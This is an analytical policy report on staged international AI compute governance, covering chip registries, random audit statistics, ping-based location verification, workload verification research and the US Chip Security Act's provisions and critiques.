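Many of the later steps need technology that hasn't been built, and the international ones need an agreement that doesn't exist. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough about superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) to stop working towards it. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the assurance dilemma.

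A summit between the two countries' presidents in Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for official talks on AI safety. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes these talks as vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Such talks are still a long way from an agreement to let each country inspect the other's data centres.

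Supporters therefore see the first steps as a way to keep later options open. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system in advance, with enough legal authority and precedent that governments could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Belfield similarly argues that strengthening export controls "preserves the option" of using the chip supply for other purposes later.

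An option is worth buying if it costs less than the chance of needing it multiplied by the benefit of having it ready. Suppose a registry costs $100 million a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of an emergency in which governments would want to limit AI training. The registry is worth its cost if it would prevent more than $10 billion of damage in that emergency. That is a low threshold for a real catastrophe, but the calculation assumes that governments could impose the limits once they had found the chips.

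### Four sequences

Belfield modelled his Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs above a set size. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted a complete treaty and outlined how to reach it. Plan A, the American-Chinese deal that Scott Alexander defended, appears in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) launched it in July as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

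| | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button | Scher and colleagues' treaty | AI Futures Project's Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Unique chip identifiers and a registry | Rules on chip production, access and use, with a compute threshold | US-Chinese declaration, chip tracking, research on verification | Countries declare their computing facilities; US and China take joint control of new chips |
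| Later steps | Chain of custody and random audits; security features on chips; no large chip exports to non-members | Customer checks, licences and caps built into chips; then audits; then revised rules | Confidential disclosures; tests of verification; a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audited data centres; a pause in training; training resumes under shared limits |
| What triggers the next step | Technical readiness, then a political decision | Training above the threshold triggers a halt; audits and model tests lead to new rules | Growing political will | A deal in 2029, then proof that each side is complying |
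| Who enforces | Chip-producing allies, with an international AI agency checking compliance | Regulators, helped by hardware that blocks forbidden runs | A coalition led by the US and China | The US and China, auditing each other |
| Stated aim | Stop risky AI from spreading and reward safe development | Prevent the training of uncontrollably powerful models | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely | Delay superintelligence until 2040 and avoid a race |

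Belfield's phases build on one another most directly. Once the registry existed, companies would keep a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip, so that if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would visit suppliers and data centres at random, and they wouldn't need to check many chips. If smugglers had diverted 1% of the chips in the registry, auditors looking for 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would need the identifiers to tell one chip from another.

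The third phase would add features to the chips themselves, such as location verification, limits on how many chips can link together, and remote shutdown. Belfield puts these third because they take time to develop and shouldn't make the chips slow, expensive or insecure. In the last phase, countries that didn't meet the standards of a new International AI Agency couldn't import large numbers of advanced chips.

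Only the countries that dominate chip production (the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would have to take an active part. Belfield expects some large importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent this. He thinks the arrangement would be better for China than the 2024 export controls because it would give China a way to regain access.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare hardware limits, chip tracking and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if any leg is missing. They don't propose introducing the three gradually. Their stages form a cycle within the finished system, in which governments set a rule, enforce it, check whether people complied, and revise it. For example, regulators could lower the computing threshold if a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing. By their account, some of the hardware isn't ready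 for deployment, so nobody could set up the full system today.

Scher and colleagues present their six stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, while both countries started tracking chips. The two countries would then share confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems and the data centres running them, and they would give notice of large training runs. The treaty would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tested ways of checking them. The last two stages concern how to make superintelligence safe and then build it.

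The treaty itself would move much faster. Countries would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 in the second year. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate, as a last resort, to sabotage or air strikes on AI facilities. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

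Plan A has less of a build-up. In the scenario, the US and China make their deal in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, then the whole world pauses new training, and after long negotiations training resumes under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that the two governments would order chip manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers, search for the chips already in use, and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", data centres that the other side could audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together.

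Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects this search to find 98.5% of existing chips. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so 1.5% of their share would be roughly 11,000 H100-equivalents. At its rated speed, a hidden cluster of that size would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day, but would need more than three months to reach 10²⁶. The hidden stock would be much larger by 2029, but the AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden chips would still need over a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Plan A can therefore tolerate a gap that would be a serious problem for a treaty with a much lower limit.

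### What governments could use now

Workload verification means confirming what kind of computation a data centre is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into checking that declared work is what the developer says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work, in known data centres or hidden ones. A chip registry helps mainly with finding hidden chips.

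A verifier can check declared training by repeating a small piece of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, logs the data it used in between, and hands over a digital fingerprint of each record so that it can't alter them later. The verifier picks a few intervals, trains the model again from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. Rival countries would also need a computer they both trusted for the test, since neither would want to hand its model to the other.

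It is harder to show that the chips did nothing else. An inspector could use a data centre's power consumption to estimate how much computing it did and subtract the declared work. But the estimate would have to be very accurate. At their rated speed, 20,000 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so an error of 2% could hide a training run at Scher and colleagues' limit. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among unsolved research problems.

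Software can already identify AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a classifier that was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if violations are rare. If 1 in 100 jobs were an undeclared training run and the software misclassified 5% of both violations and legitimate jobs, about 84% of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software performs when a customer deliberately disguises the work.

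Ansari sorted 20 measures by how ready they were in early 2026. He based the ratings on published research, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and didn't test the measures himself. The main ones are these, regrouped by whether they check what people do or limit it:

| Readiness | Checking | Limiting |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, licences based on developers' own reports |
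| Near term, with more engineering | Chip registry, customer checks, location verification by software | Caps on cluster size outside the chip, wider controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of what a training run did | Off-switches, remote slowdown, licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, chips that can link to only a few others |

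The table only partly supports the usual argument for staging. Controls built into chips need years of research, but governments could already license large training runs and send inspectors, and they have restricted chip exports since 2022. A registry is usually considered the easy first step, but it needs more preparation than licensing, inspections or export restrictions. Within a single country, the main reason for postponing limits is therefore political. The technical argument is much stronger for a treaty between rivals, because neither side could rely on the other's reports.

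Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for such a treaty. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, added devices that intercept data passing between chips, and added sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could start using these human layers with relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until those are much better developed. Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but a state that let very few people know about a secret project would weaken all three human layers at once.

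Inspecting data centres is probably the most realistic of the later stages. Ansari sees no technical obstacle to inspections, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters and have inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering, so that they learn as little as possible about the owner's work.

Licences to operate could at first be ordinary legal permits. In a more ambitious version, the chip itself would check for a licence. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small circuits, spread across the chip, each control an essential part of it. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Only a new, digitally signed licence can top it up, so the chip eventually stops working if the authorities stop issuing licences.

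Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would add about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few if each circuit must also resist tampering. A milder scheme would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1% of normal. Intel already sells a similar product that lets customers pay to unlock processor features.

Ansari would settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since no chip is safe from a government with the best laboratories. Even such a government couldn't alter thousands of chips one at a time, so it would do better to plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip produced. The politics may be harder than the engineering, because countries that import chips won't want a foreign government to be able to turn those chips off, a power that nuclear inspectors don't have over reactors.

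### How long workload verification would take

Estimates of how long the technology would take to get ready vary widely, partly because they cover different equipment. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres would take one or two years. He wrote some of Plan A, though, and recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, it would take a few years to be able to check AI in data centres using purpose-built devices installed there.

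Controls inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. So a deal in 2029, as in Plan A, would have to rely mostly on equipment added to existing chips.

Much of that equipment is still at the design stage. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system for existing AI hardware that would keep confidential data inside the monitored building. The draft is meant to let critics find flaws on paper before anyone tries to break a version in the laboratory. Comments on the draft pointed out that when a developer trains a model across several data centres, the links between them carry an enormous amount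 of data and are hard to secure.

Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove mathematically that it had followed a rule without revealing anything else about its model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent studies consider these proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. They write that, for now, compute rules depend on developers' own reports.

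Research on verification is growing. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, where the methods discussed included zero-knowledge proofs, repeated computation and physical sensors. In late November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint review of verification methods, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They conclude, more cautiously than Alexander, that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements the US and China could both accept will take more research and testing.

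Engineers also need to know which rules they will be checking. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, asks companies and governments for guidance on this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Some tools can check several rules, but others work for only one, such as a rule that a company may run only models that have passed certain tests. This complicates the staged approach, since politicians put off choosing limits partly because the tools aren't ready, and engineers can't finish some of the tools until they know the limits.

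### Whether the first stage would lead to the others

Staged control could easily stop at the first stage. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies also have many to protect. The convention's members still rely on non-binding measures to build confidence.

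*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing but has no real procedures for deciding what to do next. Belfield's phases and Scher and colleagues' stages have a similar weakness. They advance when technology or politics allows, and neither proposal specifies a measurable event that would oblige anyone to act, so officials could always find a reason to wait.

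Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks other countries would be a much larger obstacle than Plan A allows for, and one that better records of where chips are wouldn't remove. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would all bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. The plan would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which Friedman says treats those countries as convenient locations.

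Supporters can reply that a registry would be useful even if no later stage followed, because it would help enforce existing export controls. They also think politics could change suddenly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments, including rivals, cooperated fairly quickly. They suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could have the same effect. These examples are selective, since many disasters have produced no treaty, but preparing for a crisis makes sense even if most crises wouldn't lead to a treaty.

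Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, no longer thinks the US should wait for a deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, he would have the US regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The smaller steps he proposes include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He argues that slowing the US would slow China too, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress. These steps would avoid the delay of negotiating a treaty, but the US would lose part of its lead if he is wrong about China.

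Other critics worry, conversely, that the first stage would lead too easily to the later ones. The surveillance objection to Plan A is more persuasive against those later stages than against chip tracking. As algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer chips to train an equally capable model, so a regulator has to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would already monitor clusters that a small company could afford. They accept that if this continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too, and that monitoring those would be wrong. Partly for this reason, they would also restrict some AI research, which is another intrusive control.

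Voters might have little say in these changes. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a technical body could change important definitions and methods unless an executive council vetoed the change. The council's only initial members would be the US and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, citing the European Commission's power to update the EU's thresholds without full approval from Parliament. There is a good reason for this, since AI changes faster than most legislatures can act, but it means that a parliament could approve a modest reporting rule and later find that it covered far more people.

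Like Alexander, Scher and colleagues reply that power would be more concentrated without an agreement, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a strong argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they advise caution with devices that can enforce rules as well as check them, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A power meter can reveal a violation but can't stop a chip, so a government with only meters would need new hardware to shut chips down remotely, and its opponents would have years to object.

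Scher and colleagues warn that moving slowly lets more chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, regulators would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive than controlling training. Their own staged path runs these risks, but they argue that governments aren't yet willing to do more.

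Governments would find research the hardest part of the plan to speed up in a crisis. They could pass an emergency law in days, but Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take at least five and a half years to become widespread. If governments put off the research as well as the limits, they could use a registry to locate the chips in an emergency, but they would have to send inspectors or cut off the electricity to stop anyone from using them.

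## The first stage: recording and locating chips

To keep track of AI chips, a government needs to know who is supposed to have each one and whether they still have it. The industry has had little reason to find out. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, and he called the supply chain "complicated and vast".

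### A chip's life in the registry

No country has a full registry of AI chips. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, recommends a large part of one. It proposes that BIS, the bureau that administers American export controls, use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled AI chip leaves the US, moves on to another country or changes owner. A full registry would also cover manufacture and retirement, and it could work like this:

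| Event | Who reports it | What they record | What a regulator can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Identifier, model, date | Packaging company's count of finished chips |
| First sale | Chip designer | Buyer and destination | Buyer's confirmation |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | Designer's deliveries |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Owner and site | Shipping and customs papers |
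| Resale or move | Old and new holders | Date, parties, new site | Each other's reports |
| Stocktaking | Current holder | Identifiers of all chips on hand | The registry's list for that holder |
| Retirement | Holder and recycler | Reason, proof of destruction | Each other's reports, repair records |

The designer would give each chip its identifier. A printed serial number is good enough for counting inventory, but someone could copy it onto another chip. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is much harder to copy. The chip uses the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have such keys.

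Both the seller and the buyer must report each sale because a chip often changes hands several times. It may go from the designer to a server maker, then a distributor, then a reseller, and finally to whoever will run it. Suppose a distributor reports selling 2,000 chips to a reseller, but the reseller confirms only 1,900. The other 100 stay on the distributor's account until one of the two companies explains the difference. This keeps the chain of custody intact and gives the distributor a strong reason to complain quickly if the reseller's numbers are wrong.

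A registry would have to record installations as well as sales, because sales records would miss the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

Retirement is the easiest stage to overlook. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips failed each year, the owner would retire 5,000 of them, and a dishonest owner could report another 500 working chips as failed and sell them. The registry therefore needs proof of destruction from someone other than the owner. Repairs cause a similar problem, because a manufacturer may replace a broken chip with one that has a different identifier. Someone has to record both the returned chip and its replacement.

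### Reconciling factory output with declared holdings

Regulators could check the whole registry with simple arithmetic:

chips at the start of the year + new chips − retired chips = chips that owners should now have

Suppose the registry lists 1,000,000 chips at the start of the year. Packaging companies report finishing 400,000 more, of which 10,000 fail the designers' tests, and owners retire 30,000. Owners should then have 1,360,000. If they declare 1,352,000, 8,000 are unaccounted for. Shipping records might show that 6,000 of those were in transit on the day of the count, which leaves 2,000 to look for.

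Because every chip has an identifier, the regulator would have a list of those 2,000 chips and the last recorded holder of each. Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting for uranium and plutonium, but they have to allow for measurement errors and material stuck in pipes. Chips can be counted exactly, so an unexplained gap is harder to excuse.

The numbers can still add up when someone is cheating. A factory worker could label good chips as rejects and sell them, so inspectors would also need to see rejected chips destroyed. Two companies could also conspire. If a reseller reports a sale to a data centre in Malaysia and an accomplice there confirms it, the records match even if the chips are in China. To discover this, someone has to check the chips themselves.

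### Random audits

Belfield's random audits would need only a small sample, and a short formula shows how small. Let f be the share of chips that are missing and n the number that auditors check. Each randomly chosen chip has a 1 − f chance of being where it should be. The chance that all n are there is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of chips are missing and auditors check 300 at random, the chance that none of the 300 is missing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

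| Share missing | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 2,995 |

The number of chips auditors must check to detect a given percentage missing hardly depends on the size of the registry, as long as the registry is much larger than the sample. But a small percentage of a very large registry can be many chips, and an audit can miss them. If 0.1% of five million chips were missing, an audit of 300 would probably find nothing wrong. Those 5,000 chips, if they were H100s running at their rated speed, could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty in a little over two days.

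The formula also assumes that auditors choose chips from the whole registry. If there are 100 data centres, a sample of 300 chips could require visits to nearly all of them. At $10,000 a visit, each round of audits would cost about $1 million. Visiting only three data centres and checking 100 chips at each would cost much less, but if all the missing chips belonged to one data centre, auditors would have only a 3% chance of visiting it.

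A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone stole a chip. If clerical errors made 0.5% of the records wrong, auditors checking 300 chips would find at least one discrepancy 78% of the time, even if every owner were honest. They would need to follow up each discrepancy and look for patterns, such as a single reseller whose chips keep going missing.

### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS works poorly for this because its signals are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

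A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server records how long this took. The chip can't sign in advance because the number is new each time, and no other computer can sign for it without the key.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign the message.

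Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need nearly 20 milliseconds to answer over fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip isn't in China. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, and forwarding the message through a computer in Malaysia only adds to the delay.

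The 1,000 km limit assumes the signal travels by fibre. Radio and laser signals travel about 50% faster through air or space, so a very cautious regulator would treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 km. This wider limit would still rule out Hainan in this example.

A smuggler could add delays to confuse the system. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that this would probably give the chip a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole world, and so alert the regulator. A more serious attack would be to extract the chip's key and put it in a small device near the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stresses that the method has to resist people with strong motives to provide false locations.

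Accuracy depends on having enough servers near the chips. Research that Kohls published in 2022 found a median error of under 100 km, easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. Chips near a border are harder to place. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, while a 1-millisecond reply would put the chip within 100 km of the server, in or very close to Vietnam.

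Setting up the system looks inexpensive. IAPS puts the initial cost at under $1 million. AI Frontiers notes that chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so mainly their software would need to change.

The biggest limitation is that a chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected. A smuggler can hide a chip's location by keeping it off the internet, and the chip will still work. A missing response is still a useful clue if a registry shows that the chip should have started responding weeks ago. Without a registry, nobody would know to expect a response. The registry matters most for chips that smugglers take before they are installed.

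Honest owners' chips will sometimes fail to respond too. If a regulator checked a million chips every week and 0.1% failed to respond because of repairs or network faults, there would be 1,000 cases a week to explain. Investigators would do better to look for groups, such as 2,000 chips from one order that all stopped responding on the same day.

### What CSET found

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared five main ways of locating chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the signal-delay method, which they call ping-based location verification. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published their report, *Tracking AI Chips*, in October 2026, and Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner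 (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*

CSET judged each method of locating chips on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four standards. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets the four standards, which for now means those two.

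The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never did better than pings. This isn't very surprising, since an extra ping costs almost nothing, while an extra inspection means sending someone to another data centre. The result is still impressively consistent, although a simulation can cover only the smuggling methods that researchers think to include.

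Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and that inspections would help follow up suspicious results. CSET's *export controls* page concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a few inspections. An inspector can visit a data centre with no internet connection, and can find out whether a chip that has stopped responding is broken or gone.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says there is no way to know how much smuggling they would deter. BIS badly needs leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China.

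### Nvidia's tool

Nvidia already has a product that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor how their chips are performing at different data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also show which country the chips are in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

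Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is for customers who want to monitor their own equipment. Installation is optional, so smugglers wouldn't use it. It is closer to CSET's category of inventory software than to its ping category, and CSET doesn't consider inventory software secure enough. The tool suggests that Nvidia could build location checks, but it is weaker evidence that Nvidia has built them.

Nvidia seems to agree that chip tracking is feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry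 Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in saying that it is practical. But Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that other people have shown the method working on Nvidia H100s.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. Supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

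The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text would further restrict China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The article mentions three chip measures. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was one of three under consideration in November, but it isn't law until both chambers have passed the defence bill and the president has signed it.

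The fullest recent version of the Act is an amendment that Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered to the House's defence bill in June. Negotiators may have changed its details since. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives most of the decisions to the Commerce Secretary, who would consult the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary could accept any of these methods, or a combination:

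- regular audits or stocktaking at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation the Secretary trusts, with American companies also certifying that they control the chips' operation, repair and disposal
- pings to a trusted server
- anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chips

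The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a buyer in a country with a lot of smuggling might have to accept pings, while an American cloud company could sign a statement about its data centres in Britain.

If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Deadline | What Commerce has to do, or may do |
|---|---|
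| 29 July 2027 (210 days) | Report to Congress on costs and recommended methods |
| 27 September 2027 (270 days) | Publish a draft rule |
| 31 December 2027 (one year) | Issue the final rule and start requiring checks on exported chips |
| 31 December 2028 (two years) | Report on possible improvements, then again in each of the next three years |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Require the improvements, if the Secretary wants to |

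The Secretary may also keep a registry of exported chips that records each chip's location and current user, and may demand the information needed for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips. Companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, wouldn't have to add security features, but Commerce could apparently still ask them how many chips they had made. It could then compare factory output with declared holdings.

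The Act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute probably keep most of it at home, so even a complete export record would omit a very large part of the total. That scope suits a law against smuggling, but it is a poor basis for regulating the biggest training runs, many of which take place in America.

The Act does not direct the Secretary to require remote shutdown, features that stop a chip from working outside a given area, or physical changes to chips, but it also does not clearly forbid the Secretary from requiring them under other laws.

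The costs to the government look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million through 2031. It expects the cost of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year for companies that don't need export licences, but that figure is a legal threshold rather than an estimate of the likely cost. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the checks, because companies that already need a licence don't count as facing a new mandate.

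### Inspections and deadlines

Some of the Act's critics think it is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide evidence, or borrow chips to fill empty racks. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible, because the audit formula works only if owners can't predict which chips auditors will check.

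Supporters can reply that "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and that Commerce could require them in its final rule. Inspectors could also have each chip sign a message with its key, which would reveal a borrowed chip if its identifier belonged to another site. The choice of auditor may matter as much as the timing. The Act would allow companies to check chips they or their customers control, and a seller has little reason to look hard for violations by a valuable customer. A rule that used pings for routine checks and government inspectors for a few random ones would be much stronger than one that relied on companies' statements.

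Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The 2025 Senate bill required chips to have location verification within 180 days. The deadline is now a year, and location verification has become one option among several. The first assessment of improvements is due after two years instead of one, and Commerce "may" require improvements where the earlier bill used "shall". In the worst case, stronger checks would begin about four years after the law passed.

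The March text that Rehman quotes also said that the final rule would include a duty to report failed checks to BIS. The June amendment says only that the rule "may" include one. This could be the most damaging change, because investigators can't act on failures they don't know about.

A year's delay would leave many chips uncovered. At recent growth rates, most of the computing power in place when the rule took effect would date from the year Commerce spent writing it. The rule applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover chips already abroad until they moved again.

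Commerce could act before the deadlines. Officials need some of the time to consult companies, set up servers and work out what to do in countries with strict data laws. If a rushed system had a security flaw, it would be hard to fix after companies had installed the system on millions of chips. But working prototypes exist, and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports the Act, says the method can use security features that advanced chips already have. A basic version for the highest-risk countries would probably not need a full year.

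### Security flaws and lost sales

Other critics think the Act goes too far. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that had a backdoor for the authorities. Officials repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

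The Center for AI Safety replies that location software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, without showing anyone what models the chip was training or what data it was processing. Chipmakers already collect more revealing information from their customers, such as power consumption and temperature. Companies would hold most of the location data themselves and prove to the government that their chips were in permitted places.

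This is a good answer to the Clipper comparison, because the Clipper chip gave the government access to people's messages and a ping doesn't need that access. Bugs are still a risk, since any software that answers messages from outside gives hackers something to attack. Chips in highly secure data centres may also have no outside connection, which would leave them unable to answer a ping. Allowing audits at those sites, as the Act does, is probably the best solution.

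Some buyers will worry more about later controls. IAPS writes that regulators could eventually combine location information with other features to lock chips remotely or slow them down. The Act doesn't require this, but a foreign customer may fear that a future American government will. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that Beijing has already complained about alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip it designed for China. If buyers elsewhere share that suspicion, they may turn to other suppliers, and the US would lose both the sales and the information that came with them.

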